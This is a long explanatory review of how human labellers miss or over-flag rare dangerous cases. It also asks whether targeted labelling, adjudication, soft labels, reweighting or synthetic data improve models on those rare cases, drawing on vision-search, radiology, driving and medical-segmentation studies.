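
The simple calculation uses only $\bar{q}^2$, which is correct if every case is equally difficult, because the variance is then zero. The more errors concentrate on a few difficult cases, the larger the variance and the less a second opinion adds.

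Experiments in which people search the same picture twice suggest that both kinds of error occur. Wolfe (2024) found that most misses in a basic search task were random, so a second look would often have caught the target. But in *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target*, some targets were harder to find than others. In pictures with such targets, people missed the same one both times in 12.8% of cases, almost twice the 6.8% expected from random misses. The same person looked both times, and two different people might miss fewer of the same targets. But even several experts may not be enough, as with the difficult skin lesions in Cino and colleagues' study.

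### People miss what they seldom see

The calculations above assume that a labeller catches 90% of true cases however rare they are. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people looked for tools in crowded pictures and missed 7% of them when half of the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1 in 100 did. Psychologists call this rise in misses the low-prevalence effect.

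People may miss rare targets because they get used to answering "no" and do so too quickly. Fleck and Mitroff tested this in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* with 20 young adults, half of whom could press a key to reverse their previous answer. Without the key, people missed 10% of targets when half of the pictures contained one and 31% when 2% did. With the key, they missed 4% and 10% respectively. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that people had usually noticed the target but had already pressed the wrong button. The experiment had only ten people in each group, so it could not rule out a smaller effect of rarity. In later experiments with realistic X-ray images of luggage, people still missed a larger share of targets when targets were rare, even if they could correct their answers.

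*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) reports the most relevant test for medical labelling, which took place in a working hospital. The researchers added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal screening work of 14 radiologists, spreading them over nine months so that cancers still made up only about 1% of cases. Each mammogram went to one radiologist, and together they missed 15 of the 50 cancers, or 30%. Later, six of the radiologists read all 100 mammograms in a single session and missed an average of 12% of the cancers. Each of the 15 cancers missed during normal screening was found by at least one of the six, and seven were found by all six.

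The two settings differed in more than prevalence. In the single session, the radiologists knew they were in an experiment and that no patient's treatment depended on their answers. Evans and colleagues argue that this should have made them less careful. The clinic's miss rate is also based on only 15 misses, with a 95% interval of roughly 19% to 44%, but the single session's 12% is still well below that range.

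Misses may be even more common when a target is extremely rare. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches from a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Some of the difference may come from unfamiliarity, because players had few chances to learn what the rarest items looked like.

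### A stricter threshold

Some experiments have found no such effect. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* reports no increase in misses when lesions became rare, even among novices, and suggests that the task may have been too easy. In a laboratory study, Gur and colleagues found that prevalence did not change how well radiologists separated diseased from healthy cases, as measured by AUC. But as Evans and colleagues point out, AUC doesn't depend on where a reader sets the threshold for reporting disease. When Gur and colleagues reanalysed their data, they found changes in the readers' confidence consistent with a shift in that threshold.

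Signal detection theory separates the two things. If $H$ is the share of true cases a person flags, $F$ is the share of other cases they flag, and $z$ converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve, then

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(H) + z(F)\right]$$

Sensitivity, $d'$, measures how well a person can tell the two kinds of case apart. The criterion, $c$, measures how much evidence they require before they flag a case. A person who starts to require more evidence misses more true cases but raises fewer false alarms.

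Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed more evidence before reporting one. Their criterion was 1.8 standard deviations stricter on average, while sensitivity hardly changed. Professionals were about as susceptible as novices. The true effect is probably smaller, because small studies reported larger effects than big ones, a common sign that weak results went unpublished. More than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons also lacked the data needed for the analysis. In most of the experiments, targets appeared 2% to 5% of the time, so the evidence is thinnest for the very rare cases that matter most for safety.

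The hospital result does not fit this pattern perfectly. False alarms fell from 27% in the single session to 20% in the clinic, while misses rose from 12% to 30%. If only the criterion had changed, that drop in false alarms would have raised misses to about 17%. Distraction in the clinic may explain the rest of the increase, but with so few cases it could also be chance.

If rarity mainly changes labellers' threshold for flagging a case, selecting likely cases for labelling should also reduce the share of dangerous cases they miss, because they might see one in every three examples instead of one in every thousand. But they may also flag more borderline cases, so labels from selected and random batches may not follow quite the same definition.

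### When a category widens instead

Rarity can also have the opposite effect. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed 21 students 1,000 dots, one at a time, in colours from purple to blue, and asked whether each was blue. Students for whom blue dots became rare began to say yes to purplish dots they had earlier rejected. Students who saw a steady share of blue dots did not make this shift.

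The effect persisted when the researchers warned people that blue dots would become rarer, told them to be consistent, or paid them for consistency. When blue dots became more common instead, people called fewer dots blue. The category also widened when people judged whether faces were threatening and whether research proposals were unethical. Judging such proposals is much like labelling text for a content filter. If a filter removes most hateful posts, labellers who check the remainder may start to mark milder ones as hateful, and the developers could wrongly conclude that the filter had stopped improving.

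In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) explained why the two lines of research disagreed. They repeated the dot experiment online and analysed 51 people, each of whom did the task once with immediate feedback on every answer and once without. When blue dots fell from 50% to 10%, people called fewer dots blue with feedback and more dots blue without it. They suggest that people without feedback notice they are calling dots blue less often and try to compensate, while people with feedback notice that most of their mistakes are now false alarms and become stricter.

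A second experiment, with rounded and bumpy shapes, gave similar results, except that the category did not widen for people who had already done the task with feedback. Caruso and colleagues likewise found in their analysis that feedback after every answer increased the shift towards strictness by about one standard deviation, though the 95% interval was wide, from 0.08 to 1.86.

The widening does not always appear. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments on road hazards and on cancerous blood cells in which people without feedback did not reliably become stricter or more lenient. Albrecht and Spektor, in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, note that researchers have found the widening in judgements of women's body size but not men's. They also cite work in which the widening shrank or disappeared when the remaining examples of the rare category covered a wider range.

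Developers therefore can't assume that labellers' errors will always lean the same way. Labellers may gradually start flagging too much if they never learn whether they were right, or too little if their answers are marked immediately. One way to detect either change is to repeat the same borderline examples in every batch and compare the answers over time.

### Attempts to reduce misses

Many attempts to remove the low-prevalence effect have failed. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, list several, including making people wait before they answer, showing them half of the picture at a time, and using an eye tracker to point out the parts they had not looked at. Two people searching the same pictures missed fewer rare targets in one experiment but not in another. Asking people to choose the object that looked most like the target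 removed the effect but produced a false alarm on every picture without a target. The effect came back when a second question let people reject their choice.

*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only one of seven remedies tested by Wolfe's group helped people find more rare targets. The researchers inserted bursts of pictures that often contained a target and told people afterwards whether they had been right, but false alarms also rose. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that rewards can also weaken the low-prevalence effect. Caruso and colleagues describe a mammography task in which feedback that exaggerated people's misses made them too ready to report cancer. A developer who used such feedback would have to deceive the labellers, and might lead them to report too many rare cases instead of too few.

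Becker and colleagues tested a version of the burst method that would be easier to use at work. They mixed 50 pictures with a known target into 250 ordinary ones, 10% of which had a target, and gave feedback only on the known ones. The 50 students who worked this way found more of the targets in the ordinary pictures, with no increase in false alarms. Another 52 students, who saw the extra pictures in a single burst, improved about as much. Airports already do something similar to train and monitor their staff, by inserting images of fictitious weapons into images of real bags. Labelling companies often mix in test items in the same way to catch careless workers.

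The improvement depended on what the researchers seeded. In a second experiment, students searched for the letters T and O. When all the seeded pictures contained a T, the students found more Ts but no more Os. In a third experiment, seeding raised the share of targets found from 68% to 76%, but eye tracking showed that people did not inspect more of the picture. They looked first at objects resembling the target they had seen most often, which may explain why seeding Ts did not help the students find Os.

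Seeded items can therefore help labellers find more of a known danger, but are unlikely to help with a kind nobody has thought to seed. They also take time to label. In the first experiment, seeding raised the overall share of pictures with a target from 10% to 25%. To reach 25% when only 1 real case in 1,000 is dangerous, developers would have to add about 330 seeded items for every 1,000 real ones, a third more work. Fewer might be enough, but the experiments did not test such low prevalence.

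### A test on driving hazards

The studies so far used targets with a known answer. With difficult cases, it may be unclear whether two labellers disagree because one made a mistake or because they apply different standards.

Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?*, asked five people to judge 151 scenes from WOD-E2E, Waymo's collection of difficult driving scenes. Each scene showed the path an expert driver took and the path a driving model planned. The labellers decided whether the model's path added any danger, and could answer "not sure". The three labellers who were researchers on the project agreed with one another more often than the two outsiders did.

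The measure was Fleiss' kappa, which compares the agreement among several labellers with the agreement that chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{\bar{P} - \bar{P}_e}{1 - \bar{P}_e}$$

Here $\bar{P}$ is the average share of pairs of labellers who agree on a case, and $\bar{P}_e$ is the probability that two answers drawn at random from the whole set match. As with Cohen's kappa, 0 means chance agreement and 1 means complete agreement. The researchers scored 0.71, with an "overlap rate" of 79.3%.

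That rate is presumably the share of scenes on which all three labellers agreed. When one of them dissents, only one of the three pairs agrees, so the average agreement between pairs is then $0.793 + 0.207/3 = 0.862$. If 59% of all answers were "danger", two random answers would match with probability $0.59^2 + 0.41^2 = 0.516$, and kappa would be $(0.862 - 0.516)/(1 - 0.516) = 0.71$. The 59% split is not reported, but it reproduces the reported kappa.

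With training, people who are not researchers may also be able to do this work. At first, two of the three researchers were almost as inconsistent as the outsiders. They became more consistent after the team added more examples to the instructions, including some showing when to count a possible future risk as a danger. The team did not have time to train the outsiders in the same way, which it lists as a limitation of the study.

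The agreement also looks better than it would in ordinary use. Sun and colleagues removed scenes with an obviously uncertain future before the labelling began, and left "not sure" answers out of the comparison. About half of the remaining scenes were dangerous, which makes a high kappa much easier to achieve. The two labellers in the scan example, who catch 90% of true cases and wrongly flag 1% of others, would have a kappa of 0.80 if half of the scans showed the finding. If the scans were chosen at random and only 1 in 1,000 showed it, they would agree on 98% of scans, almost all of them obviously harmless, but their kappa would be only 0.07.

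Sun and colleagues describe four scenes on which their labellers disagreed. In two, some labellers thought a drift to the left was harmless because they believed the road was one-way or saw no oncoming traffic. In the other two, where one path led towards traffic cones and the other onto the double yellow lines, some considered the drift too small to matter or missed it because they had not used the magnifier carefully. A more careful look could correct such oversights, but whether a small drift counts as dangerous depends partly on how cautious a driver should be.

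### What can developers do about difficult cases?

Clearer instructions are usually the cheapest way to reduce disagreement. In the driving study they brought two people's answers much closer together, and OpenAI's moderation team relied on them too. But someone must first decide how to label the borderline examples, and the labellers then learn that person's standard. Sun and colleagues told their labellers to be cautious and to count any plausible future risk. A higher kappa after such training means people apply the same rule more consistently, but the rule may still be poor.

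An "unsure" option lets people avoid guessing, but developers must decide how to treat those answers. Redwood Research counted them as injuries, which makes a filter more cautious and increases false alarms. Leaving the cases out makes the labels look cleaner but removes some of the difficult examples developers were trying to collect. Neither approach corrects the errors of people who are confidently wrong, such as those who never noticed the traffic cones.

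Removing disputed cases can also make a model look much better. Sun and colleagues trained small models to predict the researchers' labels. One scored 72% on the full test and 93% after the team removed scenes on which the researchers had disagreed. A larger model rose from 72% to 100%. The higher scores are consistent with a reduced test of just 14 scenes, so they are very imprecise. They also come from a test that left out the hardest cases.

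Adjudication keeps the disputed cases and settles them by discussion or by a senior expert's decision. In the scan example, two labellers who each see all 100,000 scans disagree on about 2,000 of them. If three experts discuss each of these for five minutes, their time will total about 500 hours and cost roughly $52,000 at $105 an hour, the average Mercor said it paid its experts. If the experts always reach the right answer, the final labels catch 99 of the 100 true cases, and 91% of the positive labels are right.

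Expert adjudicators see only the cases on which labellers disagree, though. If both labellers flag the same harmless shadow, nobody reviews it. Only about 18 of the 2,000 disputed scans show the finding, so after hundreds of false alarms the adjudicators may become too ready to dismiss the next scan. They may also defer to the most senior or confident person in a discussion.

Hiring experts from the start helps when a case requires knowledge that ordinary labellers lack. But experts cost several times as much per hour and are still subject to the low-prevalence effect, as the radiologists showed. They also cannot supply information that an image does not contain.

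Developers can also keep everyone's answers instead of reducing them to one. Suppose that three of five labellers call a path dangerous. A majority vote records it as dangerous, and training pushes the model towards complete confidence. If the developers record the share $s = 0.6$ instead, a common loss for a model that gives probability $p$ is

$$L = -\left[s \ln p + (1-s)\ln(1-p)\right]$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $p = s$, so the model's best output is 60%. A system could then treat the case as doubtful and pass it to a person. Keeping all the answers also helps when only one of five labellers notices that a path leads towards the cones. A majority vote would discard that correct answer, but the full set of answers preserves it as a 20% chance of danger.

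When the true share is 60%, an estimate from five answers has a standard error of about 22 percentage points. Fifty answers would reduce this to 7 points, but the money for the extra 45 could have paid for single labels on 45 other cases. The share also does not show why people disagreed. If four of five labellers call a gap safe, the share who call it unsafe is 20% whether the four missed the cones or saw them and still thought the gap was safe. A second look would settle the disagreement only if they had missed the cones. To find out which happened, developers have to ask labellers for their reasons, which takes longer than the seven seconds that labellers in the driving study spent on an average scene.

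## Does labelling these cases beat labelling at random?

Targeted labels often improve a model more than the same number of random ones, especially on rare cases. But the advantage disappears when the model can't learn from the chosen cases or already handles them well, and targeted labelling sometimes makes the model worse on common cases.

### What a fair comparison requires

To test targeting fairly, researchers should train two copies of the same model in the same way, one on targeted labels and one on random labels. They should then score both copies on rare and common cases separately, because an overall score would hide most of the effect.

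The two sets should also cost the same. Suppose a random label costs 10 cents, while a targeted one costs 40 cents because somebody has to find the case first. For $1,000, developers can buy 10,000 random labels or 2,500 targeted ones. If the rare kind makes up 1% of all examples but half of the targeted ones, they get 100 rare examples at random and 1,250 by targeting. If searching raises the share only to 3%, targeting gives them 75, fewer than random labelling. Targeting yields more rare examples per dollar only if it raises their share by a larger factor than it raises the cost of a label.

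Kottke, Schellinger and colleagues (2019), in *Limitations of Assessing Active Learning Performance at Runtime*, reviewed ways to estimate a model's performance from the labels that an active learner had selected, and found none reliable. The labelling budget for both methods should therefore include a separate test set.

Weak baselines can also make targeting look better than it is. If nobody has tuned the model trained on randomly chosen examples, almost any other method will beat it. In *Navigating the Pitfalls of Active Learning Evaluation*, Lüth, Bungert and colleagues (2023) tuned three settings, including the learning rate, before comparing methods. Their model trained on randomly chosen examples then beat the published scores of several recent active-learning methods on two standard collections of small photographs. In one case, they reached about 44% accuracy with 200 training labels,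 whereas an earlier study had needed 1,000.

But the tuning used additional labels, five times as many as the model started with. In the smallest setting for ten classes, the model started with 50 labels and the tuning used 250 more. Training on 200 labels therefore took 450 labels in total. If the earlier study used no such extra labels, the saving was about twofold instead of fivefold.

Developers with a new, unlabelled collection need a selection rule that has already worked on other data without adjustment, because comparing several rules would mean paying to label the different examples each one picks. Lüth and colleagues therefore tested their rules on skin-lesion and traffic-camera images that they hadn't used for tuning. Entropy-based selection did worse than random choice on the traffic images when the model had no pretraining. A rule called BADGE, which picks examples that the model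 is uncertain about and that differ from one another, did no worse than random choice in any of their tests.

Active learning generally helped more on datasets with rare classes than on balanced ones. For the skin and traffic images, the researchers used balanced accuracy, which gives every class equal weight, so improvements on rare classes showed in the score.

### The Wuppertal driving experiment

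In *A-Eye*, Kowol, Bracke and Gottschalk (2022) used human drivers to find dangerous errors in a segmentation network, a model that assigns each pixel of an image to a class such as road, vehicle or pedestrian. One person at the University of Wuppertal drove a simulated car while seeing only the network's coloured map of the scene. A second person saw the scene itself and could take over, like a driving instructor. Whenever the second person intervened, the system saved the previous three seconds of driving, because the first driver had probably missed something that the network had failed to show.

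The researchers had stopped the network's training early so that it would make more mistakes, and the second driver intervened every 3.34 km on average. They collected 1,500 images from 50 incidents involving pedestrians and used them to replace 1,500 ordinary images in a training set of 5,100.

The labels for these images came from the simulator, not the drivers. It had drawn the scenes, so it could supply the correct class for every pixel. The experiment therefore tests people's ability to find useful cases, not to label them.

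The incidents also contained more pedestrians than ordinary scenes, which alone might have helped. So the researchers built a third training set with about as many pedestrian pixels as the incident set but no dangerous incidents. They trained fresh networks fully on each set and tested them on 21 new incidents and 21 ordinary scenes. The score for a class is the number of pixels in that class in both the network's output and the true labels, divided by the number in that class in either. The table gives the score as a percentage, averaged over five experiments.

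| Training set | Pedestrians, dangerous scenes | All classes, dangerous scenes | Pedestrians, ordinary scenes | All classes, ordinary scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary scenes | 46.0 | 69.5 | 49.4 | 76.1 |
| More pedestrians | 54.0 | 69.1 | 55.9 | 75.5 |
| Incidents found by drivers | 56.8 | 71.7 | 53.8 | 75.2 |

Training on the incidents raised the pedestrian score on dangerous scenes by 10.8 points, while training on additional pedestrians raised it by 8.0, so the drivers' search accounts for about a quarter of the improvement. Kowol and colleagues write that adding pedestrians had no positive effect on the class, but this contradicts their own pedestrian scores and fits only the average over all classes. On ordinary scenes, the network trained on the incidents scored 2.0 points lower on pedestrians than the one trained on additional pedestrians.

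The researchers did not report how much the scores varied between runs, so chance could explain some of the smaller differences. The test incidents also came from the same simulator and search procedure as the training incidents, which favours the network trained on them.

The training sets were the same size, but incidents took more human work to collect than ordinary scenes. At 3.34 km per incident, 50 incidents take 167 km of driving. The drivers had instructions to stay below 50 km/h, so this took two people more than six and a half hours of work combined. The simulator produced ordinary scenes without a human driver.

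### Outlining organs with 40% of the labels

*Less Is More in the Long Tail* describes a much larger comparison in medical imaging. Labelling a three-dimensional scan means outlining an organ or bone throughout it, which can take a specialist hours. The researchers collected public scans with existing outlines of 108 structures. Their training pool had 70,351 examples, each a scan paired with one structure. They hid the outlines for these examples and revealed only those that a selection method requested.

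Their method, SASS, begins by favouring small structures and those with few labels so far. Once the model performs well enough, SASS also takes into account how much each scan would change the model. The researchers measure this without a label by calculating how much an earlier version of the model would have to change to match the current version's prediction for the scan. SASS also gives priority to structures on which the model scores below the median in validation.

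The rule favoured structures with few labels. The data listed each rib and vertebra as a separate structure, so each one counted as a neglected category. In early trials, ribs and vertebrae unexpectedly took up more than 80% of the budget, and the researchers had to limit their share of each batch.

The scores below are Dice scores, which measure how well the model's outline $A$ matches the reference outline $B$:

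$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2|A \cap B|}{|A| + |B|}$$

A score of 0 means no overlap and 1 means a perfect match. "Hard" structures are the 18 on which a model trained on the whole pool scored below 0.55 in validation, and "easy" ones are the 59 on which it scored at least 0.70.

| Training data | Easy structures | Hard structures | All 108 structures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random 40% | 0.651 | 0.525 | 0.614 |
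| 40% chosen by BADGE | 0.674 | 0.549 | 0.637 |
| 20% chosen by SASS | 0.692 | 0.582 | 0.660 |
| 40% chosen by SASS | 0.715 | 0.622 | 0.688 |
| Whole pool | 0.733 | 0.610 | 0.700 |
| Whole pool, rebalanced | 0.732 | 0.618 | 0.702 |

With 40% of the labels, SASS reached 98.3% of the overall score achieved by labelling the whole pool, and did slightly better on the hard structures. Compared with random choice, it improved scores most on the hard structures, but also improved them on the easy, common ones.

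The 40% figure leaves out 15,003 labelled validation examples, which SASS used to decide what to request and the researchers used to tune it. Including them raises the number of labels it needed from about 28,000 to about 43,000. SASS still scored higher than random choice when both used about the same number of labels. At the 20% budget, it scored 0.660 with about 29,000 labels, including the validation set, while random choice scored 0.614 with about 28,000 training labels.

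The advantage over the whole pool is less impressive. Rebalancing, which shows the model examples of rare structures more often, raised the score on hard structures from 0.610 to 0.618 without any new labels. SASS scored 0.622, which is higher by less than the typical variation between runs. The comparison also slightly favours any alternative to the whole-pool model, because "hard" structures are defined as those on which that model did badly.

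The researchers did not list rebalanced training on a random 40% among their baselines, so it is unclear how much of SASS's gain over random choice a developer could get from rebalancing alone. When they added the parts of SASS one at a time, the preference for small and neglected structures contributed 2.2 of the 7.4 points.

SASS also used information that developers often lack. The structure each request concerned was known before anyone labelled it, so SASS did not have to detect that a scan contained something rare. A developer looking for an unknown kind of tumour would not have this information.

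### Questions that no model could learn

Targeting has failed in some tasks, such as visual question answering, in which a model answers a question about a photograph. *Mind Your Outliers!* (Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues, 2021) tested eight active-learning methods on this task, using five models and four collections of questions, and varied the initial labelled set from 5% to 50% of the pool. The methods generally did no better than random choice and sometimes did worse.

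To find out why, the researchers trained a model on the whole pool and tracked its confidence in the right answer to each question. Its confidence stayed low throughout training for 25% to 30% of them. The researchers examined 100 of these low-confidence questions from each of two collections, and all fell into a few recognisable groups. Some required reading text on a wall or a car, which the models couldn't do. Others required outside knowledge, such as the meaning of a symbol, or several steps of reasoning. Some were ambiguous, such as "what is on the shelf?" when several things were.

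The active learners had used much of their early labelling budget on these questions. A model that can't read is uncertain about every question that involves reading, so uncertainty sampling selects those questions, but their labels don't teach the model to read. Diversity rules also select them because they look different from the other questions.

The researchers then removed the half of the pool with the lowest combined scores for confidence and variability during training, which was mainly unlearnable questions. Active learning now needed only a third to a half as many labels as random choice to reach the same accuracy. The benefit was smaller when they removed only a quarter, and smaller still at 10%. This is good evidence that the unlearnable questions caused the failure, but developers can't use this procedure to save labels, because it requires labels for the whole pool.

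Any method also had little to gain on VQA-2, the standard collection for testing such models. Doubling the labels from 200,000 to 400,000 improved accuracy by only 2%.

Removing the questions makes active learning more efficient but doesn't make the model safer, because someone who can't see may well ask an app what a warning sign says. The solution is a model that can read, which might also make the same labels useful. Before paying for hundreds of labels of a difficult kind, developers could label a small batch and check whether the model improves on other examples of that kind.

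### Hard examples help when data are plentiful

Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond neural scaling laws*, studied the related question of whether developers who can keep only part of a labelled dataset should keep the hard examples or the easy ones. They began with a simple problem that they could solve mathematically. A "teacher" divides a space of $N$ dimensions with a flat boundary and labels $P$ random points by which side they lie on. A "student" sees the labelled points and tries to recover the boundary. Points closer to the boundary are harder.

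Which examples are best to keep depends on $P/N$, the number of examples for each quantity the student has to learn. When the ratio is high, the student's estimate of the boundary is already roughly right, and the hard points fix its exact position. When the ratio is low, the hard points give too little information about the boundary's general direction, so keeping them works worse than keeping random ones, and keeping the easy points works best. A neural network trained on photographs of everyday objects showed the same switch.

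They also found that keeping a fixed fraction of the pool, made up of the hardest examples, gives only a temporary advantage. The error at first falls much faster than with random examples, but the decline later slows to the usual rate. To preserve the advantage, developers have to keep a smaller fraction as the pool grows.

These experiments concern examples that already have labels. A developer choosing what to label must guess which examples are hard, and the guesses are least reliable when the model has seen little data. The result still suggests labelling typical examples of a rare case before difficult ones. For example, a model may have seen millions of ordinary road scenes but only ten with a horse on the road. It probably needs typical pictures of horses on roads before it can benefit from a picture of a horse half-hidden by fog.

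### How fast error falls as a group gets more labels

Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, estimated how much a model gains from additional examples of one group. They modelled the error on group $g$ as

$$r_g \approx \sigma_g^2 n_g^{-p} + \tau_g^2 n^{-q} + \delta_g$$

where $n_g$ is the number of training examples from the group and $n$ is the number from all groups. The first term is error that only the group's own examples can reduce. The second is error that examples from any group can reduce. The third, $\delta_g$, remains however many examples people label. The exponents $p$ and $q$ determine how quickly the first two terms shrink.

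The researchers fitted this formula to five datasets, letting the exponents differ between groups. In one, a model learned to tell whether the subject of a photograph travels by air or by land, and the groups were animals and vehicles. For animals, $p$ was 0.47 and the other two terms were negligible. Doubling the number of animal photographs therefore reduces the error by 28% ($2^{-0.47} = 0.72$). Halving the error takes about 4.4 times as many animal photographs ($2^{1/0.47} \approx 4.4$).

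For skin lesions in patients aged 55 or over, the exponent $p$ was only 0.20. Halving the error, measured as 1 minus the AUC, would take $2^5 = 32$ times as many examples from that group. In a dataset on income, $p$ for women was 0.018, so more examples of women made almost no difference. Different values of $p$ can fit the same data almost equally well, and Rolf and colleagues warn against reading the estimates too exactly. But the estimates differ so much between tasks that a labelling budget that halves the error on one rare group might barely change it on another.

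The formula also gives the best way to divide a fixed budget. Suppose that group $g$ makes up a share $\gamma_g$ of real cases and receives a share $\alpha_g$ of the labels. If $p$ is the same for every group, the part of the average error that depends on the division is

$$\sum_g \gamma_g \sigma_g^2 (\alpha_g n)^{-p}$$

At the best division, moving one label from any group to another brings no improvement, so the derivative with respect to $\alpha_g$ must be equal for all groups. This makes $\gamma_g \sigma_g^2 \alpha_g^{-(p+1)}$ the same for every group, and therefore

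$$\alpha_g \propto (\gamma_g \sigma_g^2)^{1/(p+1)}$$

If two groups have equal $\sigma_g$ and $p = 0.5$, and one makes up 1% of cases, the rare group's best share of the labels is $0.01^{2/3}/(0.01^{2/3} + 0.99^{2/3})$, or about 4.5%. Random labelling gives it only about 1%, which is too few even if developers care only about the average error. If an error on the rare group does 100 times as much harm, its $\gamma_g$ can be multiplied by 100, which raises its best share to about half.

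Developers don't know these numbers in advance. The researchers estimated them from a pilot sample of 5,000 book reviews, half from each of two genres, and used the estimates to choose the proportions for a larger set. On average, this reduced the error on the genre the model did worse on by more than equal or proportional shares did, without increasing the overall error. But when they repeated the pilot ten times, the recommended share of one genre in a set of 40,000 ranged from almost zero to 82%. A pilot for a rare kind of case would usually have far fewer than 2,500 examples of it.

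### What a pretrained model already knows

Most developers now start from a model already trained on a large body of data, which may not need more examples of a rare group. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* by training models on a random part of a dataset and then fine-tuning them (training them further) on new examples. For each way of dividing the data into two groups, they built 11 fine-tuning sets of equal size, in which one group's share ranged from 0% to 100%.

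A chest X-ray model was equally accurate on older patients whether its fine-tuning set contained only older patients or none. But a skin-lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source when its fine-tuning set contained no images from that source.

Neither rarity nor poor performance reliably predicted which groups would benefit. X-rays showing support devices made up less than 20% of the initial training data, but including more of them in fine-tuning did not reduce the model's error on them. Some of the groups on which the initial model did worst also barely improved. This is a serious problem for the simplest version of the proposal, in which people label whatever is rare or whatever the model gets wrong.

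A better predictor was how differently the model represented the two groups internally. The researchers compared cases with the same correct answer and measured the total variation distance between the groups, which is the largest difference in how often they fall into any one region of the model's feature space. If this distance is at most $\varepsilon$ and only the last layer of the network changes, then two fine-tuned models $\theta'$ and $\theta''$ satisfy

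$$|Acc_{\theta'}(g) - Acc_{\theta''}(g)| \le 2\varepsilon + |Acc_{\theta'} - Acc_{\theta''}|$$

The left side is the difference in their accuracy on group $g$, and the last term is the difference in their overall accuracy. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.01 and the overall accuracies differ by half a percentage point, accuracy on the group can differ by at most 2.5 points, however many examples of the group each fine-tuning set contained. In the experiments, the groups that were further apart usually benefited more, although a large distance does not guarantee an improvement.

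The researchers also tested two radiology models, each trained on more than a million images. Balancing the fine-tuning set by gender or race had little effect, but balancing it by the type or angle of the X-ray improved average accuracy on those groups by 2 to 3 percentage points. The initial models in the main experiments had already been trained on both groups, which helps explain why many effects were small. When the researchers trained models from scratch, the mix of groups affected the error up to ten times more strongly.

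Developers could measure this distance before deciding what to label, but they would need labelled examples of the rare group. Alloula and colleagues warn that the estimate tends to be too high when there are few such examples. Most of the groups they studied were also much larger than the rare groups that matter for safety. A model that treats men and women alike may still be unable to recognise a disease it has hardly seen.

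Lüth and colleagues found a related pattern when they pretrained models on unlabelled images. Pretraining improved results across their experiments but reduced the gains from active learning. Using both still gave better models than active learning alone, so developers with unlabelled data should probably pretrain first and then decide which cases still need human labels.

### Reweighting the labels developers already have

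Reweighting makes each example of a rare group count for more in training. If a group makes up 10% of real cases but only 1% of the training set, developers can count each of its examples ten times. This requires no extra labels, so targeted labelling should have to outperform it.

Giving rare examples more weight doesn't add information about them. Suppose developers want a rare group to count as much as 1,000 ordinary examples. They can label 10 examples from the group and give each a weight of 100, or label 1,000 examples from the group. The expected total loss is the same, but if the loss on one example has variance $v$, the total has variance $10 \times 100^2 v = 100{,}000v$ in the first case, which is 100 times the $1{,}000v$ in the second. One wrong label among the 10 examples also counts as much as 100 wrong labels among the 1,000.

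Rolf and colleagues compared ordinary training with reweighting on all five datasets. On the two image collections, they also tested a method that concentrates on the group with the highest error. Both methods helped most when a group had very few training examples, but they helped less than a better mix of examples did. With a good mix, they added little. On two of the three datasets without images, reweighting had little effect, and on the book reviews it increased the error.

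In the organ study, rebalancing the whole pool worked nearly as well as SASS on the hard structures and gave a better overall score. Targeting is therefore useful to a hospital that still has to pay for outlines, but one that already has them all has little reason to discard 60% of them.

### Synthetic data

Developers can also generate examples of a rare kind, as OpenAI did when it had GPT-3 write examples for its moderation filter. A simulator that draws a pedestrian can record which pixels belong to the pedestrian, so additional labels take almost no extra work. Simulation also avoids the danger of staging near-collisions on a real road.

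The Wuppertal experiment is a small test of how much can be gained without a human search. Simulating more pedestrians produced about three-quarters of the improvement on dangerous scenes. The researchers already knew that pedestrians mattered, and a simulator can easily produce more of them.

The drivers found situations that nobody had specified. In one, a pedestrian crossed the road in front of a slope, so the road seemed to end at the horizon behind him. The network trained on the drivers' incidents recognised him much better than the one trained on additional pedestrians. Once people find such a situation, a simulator could produce hundreds of variations of it, so human search and synthetic data can complement each other.

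All of the tests were run in the same simulator, in fairly good weather without rain or fog. They give no evidence about real roads, where a network may make mistakes because photographed pedestrians look different from drawn ones. To compare synthetic data with human labels fairly, researchers would need to spend the same amount on each, including the cost of building the simulator, and test both models on real cases.

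### How much harm to common cases is acceptable?

When the number of labels is fixed, each additional rare case replaces a common one. In the air-or-land task, however, the overall error rose sharply only when animals made up less than 10% or more than 80% of the training set. Between those limits, the overall error hardly changed, although the error on animals and the error on vehicles each changed a great deal. Developers could therefore label many more examples from a rare group without raising the overall error much.

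Sometimes there is a real trade-off. Let $p$ now be the prevalence of the rare kind. Suppose that targeting lowers its error rate by $\Delta_r$ and raises the error rate on common cases by $\Delta_c$. If an error does harm $h_r$ on a rare case and $h_c$ on a common one, targeting reduces the total harm when

$$p\,\Delta_r h_r > (1-p)\,\Delta_c h_c$$

In the earlier example, 100 of the 10,000 cases are rare. If targeting lowers the error rate on the rare cases from 30% to 20% and raises the rate on the others from 1% to 1.2%, it prevents 10 errors on rare cases and causes about 20 on common ones. The model's accuracy falls, but the change is worthwhile if an error on a rare case does more than twice as much harm as an error on a common one. A missed cancer easily does that much more harm than a false alarm.

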